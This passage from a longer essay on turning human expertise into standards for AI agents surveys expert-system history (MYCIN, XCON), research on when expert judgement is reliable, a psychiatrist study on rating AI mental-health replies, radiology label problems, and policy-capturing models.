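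MYCIN's builders planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they abandoned its infectious disease rules in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about results stored on another computer in the same building. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it, so they preferred to phone a specialist. Few hospitals had a computer that could run the program. MYCIN was also too narrow to be worth the cost, and doctors at a teaching hospital needed less help than other doctors. After the first three years, the project's funders paid only for the computer science.

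The builders had expected hospitals to adopt any program that solved an important problem well, and later called this expectation naive. Of these obstacles, only the narrow coverage had much to do with the interviews, because covering each new kind of infection would have required another round.

### How XCON grew

R1, later renamed XCON, checked orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. A typical VAX-11 computer had about 90 components, and the program added or replaced parts to make each order complete and drew diagrams showing how the parts fitted together. John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began work on it with the company in 1978, after three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blame those failures partly on conventional programming, which had made it hard to add new knowledge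 or see how parts of a program affected each other.

The prototype that Digital tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules. It kept making mistakes, and the company nearly cancelled the project three times. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the program had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Bobrow and colleagues heard that it was repaying its development cost every few months, although maintenance remained expensive. The numbers in the last column follow from their breakdown of 2,500 of the added rules.

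| Purpose of the added rules | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% | 1,000 |
| Minor refinements to improve output | 10% | 250 |
| Other types of computer | 35% | 875 |
| New duties, such as laying out cables | 15% | 375 |

About half of these rules improved how the program did its existing work, and the other half extended it to new products and duties. Even if the first interviews had left nothing out, Digital would still have needed more than 1,000 new rules.

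XCON's mistakes were also easier to detect than MYCIN's. A patient's recovery or death doesn't reliably show whether the prescribed drug was right, but when an order omits a part, the customer's machine has to wait for it. If nobody had mentioned a necessary fact in an interview, a customer was therefore likely to complain. Digital had a group that sorted these complaints by cause, such as a wrong part description, a wrong rule or a missing rule, and made a particular person responsible for each kind of correction.

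### The Dipmeter Advisor's first expert

The oil services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole. Its developers started in 1978 and based the first rules on one expert. Late in development, they learned that this expert worked very differently from several others in the field. Bobrow and colleagues do not suggest that the expert was wrong, but some of what the developers had recorded as the method was one person's habit, and they could not have discovered this by interviewing only that person.

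They recommend that the engineer start with a single expert, to form a coherent picture, and then watch others solve the same test cases before the design is fixed. MYCIN's builders had no good way to combine the knowledge of specialists who thought in different terms. They put one person, whom they called a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

A team at Xerox was more careful with Pride, a system that helped engineers design the paper path inside copying machines. Its interviews showed that the knowledge was spread over many engineers, some of whom could produce plausible designs but not analyse them. Before writing any code, the team produced a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, and circulated it among the experts for correction. The knowledge engineers then tried to design new paper paths by following the document exactly. Wherever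 this failed, they had found something the experts used but had not mentioned.

This test would work just as well for an AI agent's instructions. For example, an airline could ask someone who has never worked as a rebooking clerk to handle 20 past calls using only the agent's instructions.

### Where the rules fell short

Even a correct rule could leave out the reason for it. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), one of MYCIN's developers recalls understanding every word of this rule but not why it was right. The reason is that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that a child with a life-threatening infection should have the drug if nothing else would work, but nothing in the rule indicates this exception.

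Other knowledge was recorded only in the order of a rule's conditions. If a rule checked the patient's age before alcoholism, the program would not ask whether a toddler drank too much. No rule stated that toddlers are not alcoholics, so an engineer who later reordered the conditions could lose that knowledge without noticing.

*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, adds that builders often relied too heavily on textbooks and on experts' accounts of how they solved problems. Those accounts can be as mistaken as the reasons the stocking shoppers gave.

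Expert systems also lacked common sense, which an interviewer would not think to ask about either. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. The builders had already added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but they could not anticipate every impossible answer. Bobrow and colleagues called common sense a "tar pit" and advised builders to avoid tasks that depended heavily on it or on understanding people's intentions. They preferred tasks that would take an expert an hour or two. A rebooking clerk has to understand what passengers want on every call, so the job was unsuitable by these standards. The successes of expert systems in this period therefore show little about how well interviews could specify a whole role.

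Rules could also interfere with each other. When two of MYCIN's rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their certainty factors as CF₁ + CF₂ × (1 − CF₁). It ignored any possibility that scored 0.2 or less. Two weak signs of a streptococcal infection, each worth 0.1, gave 0.19, so the program ignored the infection. If a specialist added a rule for a third sign worth 0.1, the total rose to 0.27 and the program considered the infection as a possible cause. Some specialists needed to see similar rules before writing a new one, and sometimes had to understand how the program would use it, although the builders had assumed they could write each rule without looking at the others.

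Finally, the work could change. Bobrow and colleagues describe Darn, a Xerox prototype for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit that took up 30% to 50% of a repair group's resources. The team worked on it for three months and then had to stop for another three. By the time they returned, the company had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily changed circuit board, so the rules about the old disk were no longer needed, even though they may all have been correct.

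### What happened to the commercial systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and collected details about each by telephone. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. Gill found that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they performed poorly on technical measures or failed to meet economic goals. Users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies struggled to move from development to maintenance, and priorities changed.

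This is good evidence against the idea that the typical system failed because its experts could not say what they knew. MYCIN fits Gill's account, since it performed well and doctors would still not have used it. But a catalogue of commercial applications leaves out projects that collapsed during the interviews, when tacit knowledge would cause the most problems. People explaining an abandoned project over the phone may also find it easier to mention a change of priorities than to admit that the system's advice was poor.

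The managerial causes also overlap with the technical ones. Losing a developer matters most when nobody else understands the rules, and rules are hard to understand when they interact in hidden ways and the reasons for them are missing. Digital kept XCON useful by paying for years of maintenance, which a company that expected to buy an expert's knowledge once would have seen as a sign of failure.

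Companies replace ordinary software too, so we would need the survival rate of other business programs from 1987 to judge whether the expert systems' rate of one third was unusually low. Disappointment with expert systems came partly from inflated forecasts. Gill notes that the market was once expected to reach $4 billion but turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

### Could rules ever capture expertise?

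Some critics thought the whole approach was mistaken. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that people depend on rules mainly as beginners. With experience, they recognise a situation and see at once what to do. When an interviewer presses an expert for rules, the expert will go back to the ones beginners learn, so the resulting program will never be better than competent. As evidence, the brothers had a chess master play at about five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he was not consciously working through rules.

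MYCIN's builders replied that they had never set out to copy the way doctors think. A program can reach an expert's conclusions by a different method, as the beginners in the chick-sexing study did. In the blind evaluation, a program made of rules matched specialists on difficult cases, which supports the builders' reply. The Dreyfus brothers' argument is stronger for the parts of medicine that the evaluation left out, such as noticing at the bedside that a patient looks wrong.

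Harry Collins argued that an expert system can appear complete because competent users unknowingly fill its gaps with their own knowledge. MYCIN, for example, asked where an infection had entered the body, a question only someone with medical training could answer. This weakens the case that rules can fully specify expert work, although it is no objection to a program that advises doctors. The gaps matter much more for an AI agent that works alone, because nobody is there to fill them.

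In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), the anthropologist Diana Forsythe reported that the knowledge engineers she observed at work tended to treat knowledge as something solid that an interviewer extracts from an expert. They paid little attention to the social side of expert work or to the difference between what people say they do and what they actually do. Anthropologists train for years to notice these things, but many of the engineers regarded interviewing as common sense. When an interview went badly, the engineers often blamed the expert.

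Clancey reached a similar view of his own earlier work. He and his colleagues had thought of themselves as moving knowledge from experts to users, "like priests" who add nothing to the message. He came to see the rules as a model that the engineers had helped to create. Such a model leaves out much of what a medical student needs to know, including who disagrees with it, when it misleads and how to keep it up to date. If he could start again, he would have students look for cases where MYCIN failed and explain why.

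D'Agapeyeff, whose company made software for building expert systems, could not see why anyone thought experts inarticulate. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* draws on about 2,000 sets of rules built with that software, including one with some 3,000 rules that a Finnish bank used for loans to farmers. In his experience, experts talk freely if they have volunteered, trust the interviewer and are working on a real problem. He found that the best prompt is an early version of the program, because an expert who sees it make a mistake will often state a rule that nobody had heard before. In one early experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, and found that they could agree on draft rules, though these were far from complete.

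D'Agapeyeff acknowledges that his evidence is mainly anecdotal, and his company sold the tools. Still, his advice to prompt experts with real cases agrees with cognitive task analysis. His examples suggest that a large part of many office jobs is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, the kind people could state if asked.

Such interviews can bring out knowledge that an employer would hesitate to adopt. D'Agapeyeff describes a bank's program for handling the estates of people who had died. The law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, but he says an expert would treat an estate of £5,200 the same way, because the bank already had safeguards for estates just under the limit. The interview accurately recorded what experts do, but the bank's lawyers would need to decide whether an AI agent should do it too.

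### Interviewed experts and language models

Developers have recently returned to interviewing experts for rules, but now they can give the rules to a language model. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the engineering company Siemens that charts simulation results. Engineers use these simulations to compare designs, for example to make a car part lighter without weakening it. Choosing a chart that shows the important trade-off takes experience, and colleagues had to keep asking the few people who had it.

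The researchers interviewed two experts, one in simulation analysis and one in chart design, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The first expert gave clear if-then rules, which the researchers turned into ordinary program code. For example, an engineer should first check whether the simulation has converged, meaning that its results have settled. The second expert gave guidelines, such as showing no more than two quantities on a chart of the simulation's history and using dashed lines for any that have not converged, and the researchers wrote these into the model's standing instructions.

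They compared the agent with a language model that could look up the same kind of code examples but had none of the experts' rules. Twelve people rated the results of five tasks from 0 to 3.

| Task | With experts' rules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel plot, car battery | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Relation plot, car battery | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| History plot, car battery | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| History plot, electric motor | 3.00 | 0.42 |
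| Relation plot, suspension arm | 2.50 | 1.42 |
| Average | 2.60 | 0.85 |

The rules helped most with the history plots, for which the chart expert had given very specific advice. Without them, the model put 14 quantities on one chart with a scale so large that every line looked flat. In a separate comparison, the agent avoided a human engineer's mistake of drawing converged and unconverged results with identical lines. But the agent did not pick out an unusual design that a human expert's chart made obvious, and the raters disagreed about its relation plots.

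The comparison shows that two short interviews can greatly improve a model that has had no guidance. The researchers did not test a model given a good published guide to chart design, so the comparison does not show whether the interviews were needed. The raters also ranged from a simulation expert with 20 years' experience to an economist with one year of Python, so a high average is weak evidence of expert quality. Most importantly for the bottleneck, the experts stated their rules clearly and the researchers did not have to interpret them, so the study does not establish how well the method would work for knowledge that is hard to put into words.

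Language models remove some of the old obstacles. They have learned much common sense from text, so a current model would flag a sample of amniotic fluid from a man. Developers no longer have to reduce every statement to a fixed set of conditions, so an instruction can keep the words "you think" and include the reason for a rule. A model given the reason children should not have tetracycline can recognise the exception. Models can also read a patient's record or a booking history directly, which would have spared MYCIN's users most of their typing.

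Rules still interact in systems built on language models, but differently. A language model can weigh two conflicting instructions, whereas MYCIN could only add up the scores of its rules. But MYCIN's builders could list every rule behind a piece of advice, and nobody can reliably identify which of a long set of instructions led to a language model's answer. Developers therefore still need to rerun old cases after every change, as the MYCIN team did.

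The dependence on particular experts remains. Siemens relied on one person for each subject, and Ulan uulu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the rules apply elsewhere. A language model may make an expert's odd preferences harder to spot, because it can follow them fluently and give convincing reasons for them. The model also lacks knowledge that experts have neither written down nor mentioned in an interview, unless it can infer that knowledge from other text.

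Updating a system when the work changes is now easier, but someone still has to do it. If the airline changed how far it must move a flight before a passenger can rebook for free, a supervisor could correct the agent's instructions in a minute. But the supervisor would have to know that the instructions contained the old figure, and the abandoned systems Gill described suggest that companies often lose the people who know such things.

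## When should experts' judgments serve as the standard?

The experts' rules improved the Siemens charting agent because the experts were right about charts. In some other fields, experienced people's confident judgements are no better than a beginner's, so even an accurate record of them would be a poor standard for an AI agent. An employer therefore needs some reason to think the experts' judgement is good before building a standard on it.

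### When experience leads to skill

In the mid-1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. By contrast, Gary Klein, whose research on firefighters led to the critical decision method, found that fire commanders' first plan was usually good enough.

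Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about whether to trust professionals' intuitions, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for doing so. The first is a regular environment, where learnable cues reliably predict what happens next. For example, a burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses. Public information about a company, however, is almost no help in predicting its future share price, because the price already reflects that information. A regular environment can still involve chance, as poker does, as long as better decisions win more often.

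The other condition is that experts have had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

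People can't feel the difference between an intuition that comes from skill and one that doesn't, so an expert's confidence can't substitute for these conditions. An interviewer choosing whose judgement to record should consider the kind of work and the expert's history of feedback, and give little weight to how certain the expert sounds.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as the person. His review found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges and people who select staff. The first group mostly judges things that stay the same while someone examines them, and the second mostly predicts human behaviour. In the second group's fields, simple statistical formulas often outperform the professionals.

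Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, are good at checking money owed to a company but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. If so, an employer has to decide separately for each kind of judgement in a role whether to trust experts. The table applies the two conditions to three roles.

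| Role | Judgement that experience should improve | Judgement that experience may not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Rebooking clerk | Whether a passenger is entitled to a free change. The rules are stable, and the booking shows who was right. | Whether waiving a fee will keep a customer. The clerk rarely learns if the passenger flew with the airline again. |
| Maths tutor | What kind of mistake a child has made. The child's next answer is often a good test. | Whether the child will remember the method next year. Another teacher will see the result. |
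| Mental health counsellor | Whether a reply will keep the person talking. | Whether a reply will lower the risk of suicide. Deaths are rare, and people who stop coming don't explain why. |

Tutoring can also mislead, as the typhoid ward did. A tutor who gives away answers always sees a correct answer on the page and may conclude that the method works, so experienced tutors could agree on a bad habit.

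### Checking experts without an answer key

Employers often have no record of outcomes against which to check an expert. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* describes a measure for this situation, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index. It relies on the idea that a good judge gives different cases different ratings and gives the same case the same rating on another day:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

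Suppose three teachers rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, four replies to the child who said that 15 − 6 is 11, and rate the same replies again a month later. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts down from 15 to 9 | 6, 7 | 7, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Asks the child to use counters | 5, 5 | 3, 6 | 3, 2 |
| Asks whether the child is sure | 3, 2 | 2, 5 | 5, 5 |
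| Says "That was a good effort" | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 7 |
| Discrimination | 9.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Inconsistency | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| CWS | 36 | 0.95 | 36 |

Teacher A's average ratings for the four replies are 6.5, 5, 2.5 and 2, which average 4. The squared distances from 4 add up to 13.5. We multiply this by two, because A rated each reply twice, and divide by three, one less than the number of replies, to get a discrimination of 9. For inconsistency, we square the difference between A's two ratings of each reply and halve it. This gives 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, 9 / 0.25 = 36.

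Teacher B's index is close to 1, which is about what random ratings would produce, so an employer should not build a standard on B's opinions. Teacher C has the same score as A but ranks the replies in the opposite order. C may be rating, very consistently, how pleasant each reply sounds. The index can't detect this because its calculation doesn't use the correct answers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, make a similar point with an astrologer whose predictions are consistent but don't match reality.

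People with no expertise can do well on the index in practice too. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various flying scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. Some participants may have remembered their earlier ratings, so the researchers added a memory-blocking task to a second study.

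A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, but only if the cases differ in quality. If all four replies had been equally good, even the best possible judge would have rated them the same and scored zero for discrimination.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Psychiatrists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, and people already ask AI models for help with their mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree on what makes a good AI response in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. Four AI models produced 360 responses in total.

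Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on examples. Each then rated every response alone, from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the results for five of the criteria. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or random error.

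| Criterion | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, expert A | Mean, expert B | Mean, expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Severity of possible harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

All eight criteria had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by the guidelines the researchers used. Raters disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points, and least about responses on ADHD, where the average was 0.46. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

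The low coefficients partly reflect which responses were rated. Most average ratings were near 4, so the responses may not have differed much in quality, and an ICC falls when the items being rated differ little. The study is therefore good evidence that psychiatrists disagree about fairly acceptable responses, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about a dangerous one.

Interviews after the ratings suggested why the psychiatrists differed. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. Expert B wanted responses that would lead a person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Expert C stressed that a response suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and that an AI model has little information about a user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are three legitimate clinical philosophies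 and that better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

### Is it noise or principle?

The study's best evidence that the experts' disagreement was not random error comes from the criterion on boundaries. Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2, explaining that a high mark required the model to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4.

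The rubric contributed to the psychiatrists' disagreement. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist C apparently went by the missing disclaimer and A by the recommendation. Two separate yes-or-no criteria would probably have produced near agreement on what each response contained. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer is necessary, but a health service or regulator could settle that policy question without asking anyone to rate 360 responses.

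The ratings for harm are harder to interpret. The printed rubric gave a 5 to responses with no foreseeable harm, so C's average of 4.7 should mean that C found the responses safer than the others did. Jafari and colleagues instead take it as a sign that C saw the most harm, and that C was consistently strict. C may have used the scale in reverse, in which case some of the disagreement about harm was a misunderstanding. If C followed the rubric, C was strict about disclaimers and empathy but not about danger.

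A lenient supervisor and a harsh one can give consistently different ratings even if they share the same philosophy of good work. This could explain why A's rating was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons across all criteria and lower in 15%. The psychiatrists also gave their reasons after rating, so these may be no more reliable than the stocking shoppers' reasons were.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could have each psychiatrist rate some responses twice, since differences between a person's own ratings are noise. Jafari and colleagues collected only one rating of each response from each psychiatrist, so they could not measure this noise. Researchers could also add "I'm an AI, not a professional" to half the responses. If C's ratings rose and A's did not, C's ratings would reflect C's stated principle.

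Missing information also causes disagreement. Expert B pointed out that the same response might suit one patient and harm another, and that two raters might imagine different people. Telling the raters the user's age, history and access to help could remove some disagreement without changing anyone's principles.

### Four ways to handle disagreement

Averaging experts' judgments reduces noise, as it does with supervisors' ratings, and a few experts are often enough. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine. With a correlation of 0.76, the average of three doctors' judgments would have a reliability of 0.90 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and adding a fourth doctor would raise it only to 0.93. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the doctors share.

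About ten psychiatrists would have to rate each response for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.80 on active listening, and about 42 would have to for boundaries. Even a reliable average on boundaries might be meaningless. If half the raters give a response a 4 and half give it a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, though the response might contain neither.

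In adjudication, the experts discuss a disputed case until they agree, or a senior colleague decides. This works well when somebody has overlooked a fact, such as a helpline number at the end of a response. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already had a 90-minute session to align their ratings. They argue that further discussion might only produce conformity, and that adjudication assumes a correct answer that may not exist. Job analysis panels show that conformity is a real danger, but the session was short for practising eight scales, and the study did not test whether more time would help.

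Separate standards keep experts' disagreement visible. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so that each rating can be labeled with that approach. A crisis line could then use ratings from experts whose approach suits its callers. The choice is harder for a general-purpose AI model, because its next user might be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Patients as well as psychiatrists have a claim to be consulted when the standard is chosen, since strict disclaimers may discourage users who have nowhere else to turn, while loose ones may leave users unsure what they are talking to.

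The fourth method is to accept a range of answers. *Consensus Based Measurement* (2005) describes situational judgment tests that are scored from the spread of answers people give, for subjects such as emotional intelligence that have no certified experts. Suppose 12 of 20 teachers prefer counting down, six prefer counters and two prefer asking whether the child is sure. One such rule would score an AI tutor's reply by the share of teachers who prefer it, giving 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. This avoids treating a reasonable minority view as an error, but it rewards popularity, so the best answer would earn the lowest score if the two teachers in the minority were right.

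In the tests that allowed a comparison, scores based on ordinary test-takers' answers were similar to scores based on experts' answers. This is convenient for a test of everyday social skill, but for a job that requires special knowledge, it would suggest that the test measures common opinion.

A simple range would not suit the boundaries criterion either, because accepting anything from 2 to 4 would pass nearly every response. A range is more useful for setting a minimum. Even experts who can't agree on the best reply may all reject the same bad ones, and an agent should avoid those whichever philosophy its employer prefers. For disputed cases, Jafari and colleagues suggest more cautious behaviour from the system or human review.

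### What a hospital learned about labels

Experts' verdicts can also fail as a standard because they leave out how the experts reached them. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months of observation in the radiology department of a large US hospital that was considering five AI tools for reading medical images. The managers, who were radiologists, began with the developers' accuracy figures. Most of these were AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

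The figures were high, so the managers tried the tools on their own cases, and all five disappointed them. One tool meant to outline brain tumours included half the scalp in one image. The table shows what each tool's outputs were compared with, before and during the hospital's trials. The brain tumour figures report overlap between outlines instead of AUC.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' standard | Hospital's standard |
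|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray priority | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Agreed view of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |

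Looking for an explanation, the managers began to question the labels, the diagnoses that the developers and the hospital had treated as correct. Radiologists often disagree about the same image, and for bone age no outside test could show who was right. The labels also recorded only a conclusion, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what". They contrast it with "know-how", the practices experts use to reach a conclusion they can rely on. At work, a radiologist compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. In the mammogram tool's study, radiologists read the images without seeing earlier ones, because the developers wanted an even comparison with the software. Beating radiologists under those conditions doesn't show that a tool would beat them at work.

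Missing know-how may not explain all the disappointing results. Some of the brain tumour tool's training images were of much better quality than everyday scans, and a tool can fail on unfamiliar images however good its labels are. The two breast tools were developed with labels based at least partly on biopsies, which are better evidence than an opinion, but the hospital tested them mostly against one radiologist's judgement. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the radiologist may have been wrong. One manager said both had often been wrong about the mammograms.

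The hospital still continued with three tools, for reasons that had little to do with their measured accuracy. One manager thought almost anything would improve on the existing way of measuring brain tumours. The hospital would use the chest X-ray tool only to choose which patients' images radiologists looked at first, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers even changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", because the label had to show which cases were urgent.

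In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to find out what a tool's developers treated as the truth. The same question applies to an airline that asks supervisors to label calls as handled well or badly. If the supervisors see only a transcript of the call about the moved flight, they will probably approve of the first clerk, because only the booking history shows the mistake.

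## Can the standard be inferred from what experts do?

A supervisor who labels a call as handled well or badly gives a verdict without the reasoning behind it. With enough verdicts, an analyst may be able to infer that reasoning. Psychologists call this policy capturing: fitting a model to an expert's decisions instead of asking for reasons. It avoids relying on people's own accounts of how they decide, which can be sincere but false.

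### Fitting a model to an expert

Suppose an experienced rebooking clerk looks at 100 bookings and estimates, from 0 to 100, the risk that each passenger will miss a connection. The clerk knows how many minutes there are between the flights, whether the passenger has to change terminals, and how often the first flight arrives late. An analyst then uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the clerk's estimates. With invented figures, the result might be:

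risk = 70 − 0.5 × minutes between flights + 20 if the terminal changes + 0.4 × percentage of late arrivals

In this model, a change of terminals matters as much as losing 40 minutes between flights, because 20 / 0.5 = 40. An AI agent could apply this trade-off directly, even if the clerk has never thought of it that way.

The airline also needs to know whether the clerk's estimates are any good. Psychologists use the lens model for this, which Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate with doctors' estimates of how long cancer patients will live. The available facts, or cues, are the lens through which the expert sees the outcome. The analyst fits one linear model to the expert's judgements and another to the outcomes, and relates them with this equation:

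rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgements and outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the cues predict the outcome when the analyst weights them as well as possible.
- Rₛ is how closely a linear model reproduces the expert's judgements, which psychologists treat as a measure of consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, so it is high if the expert weights the cues correctly.
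- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is high if the expert knows something useful that the linear model misses.

Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.7 and C is zero. The clerk's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The model of the clerk applies the clerk's weights without the clerk's inconsistency, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

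A higher C could close the gap, but the average C that Kaufmann and colleagues report, about 0.08, would raise this clerk's accuracy only to 0.54. The clerk would need a C of about 0.50 to match the model, which might come from often noticing something outside the three cues, such as a passenger travelling with small children.

### Does the model beat the expert in practice?

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared clinical psychologists with linear models of their own judgements. The psychologists had used personality test profiles to decide whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and the models were on average slightly more accurate. Robyn Dawes used four cues to model a graduate admissions committee's decisions on 111 applicants. The model's correlation with later faculty ratings of the students was 0.06 higher than the committee's.

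Goldberg's and Dawes's results were fairly typical. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks. "Bootstrapping" means replacing a judge with a model of the judge. The models did at least as well as the judges in about four-fifths of the tasks, and their correlations with the outcome were 0.07 higher on average.

The average gain was 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10) and 0.12 for novices. Four weather forecasters, two of them students, gained nothing from models in any of four tasks, perhaps because daily feedback had already made them consistent. An airline with good clerks should therefore expect little extra accuracy from modelling them. The better reason to model them is that the weights give the airline a written policy that the clerks could not have stated themselves.

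Even that policy may depend little on expertise. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that linear models with randomly chosen weights predicted about as well as models of the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. In the clerk's case, much of the value might come from knowing that short connections and terminal changes are risky, which any employee could say.

Policy capturing also reproduces an expert's systematic mistakes. In one study included in both meta-analyses, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgements were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, and models of the pathologists did no better. An analyst who looked only at the judgements could have written a detailed policy without discovering that it did not predict survival.

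More fundamentally, regression requires someone to list the cues beforehand, and the expert's decision has to be a number or a choice from a short list. If the cues listed for the rebooking clerk omit the arrival time the passenger mentioned, the model can't give it any weight. A tutor's reply to a child is neither a number nor a choice from a list. Language models relax both requirements, because they can read hundreds of replies and describe in words what the good ones have in common.

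### What the tutoring interviews achieved

Tutoring offers the best comparison of this approach with interviews, because researchers have tried both on the same chats. Wang and colleagues worked with four maths teachers, three of whom had taught for more than eight years. Two helped develop a three-step decision model (the child's error, the strategy, and the intention behind it), and the other two checked that they could use it. Each step became a menu of options, with strategies that included asking a question, giving a hint and simplifying the problem.

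The researchers then had three language models reply to children's mistakes under four conditions: with no decisions, with a teacher's decisions for that chat, with the menus and instructions to choose from them, or with decisions picked at random. The table shows how strongly other teachers preferred each reply to the novice tutor's, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experienced teachers' own replies scored 1.26.

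| Decisions supplied | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| A teacher's | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| The model's own | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

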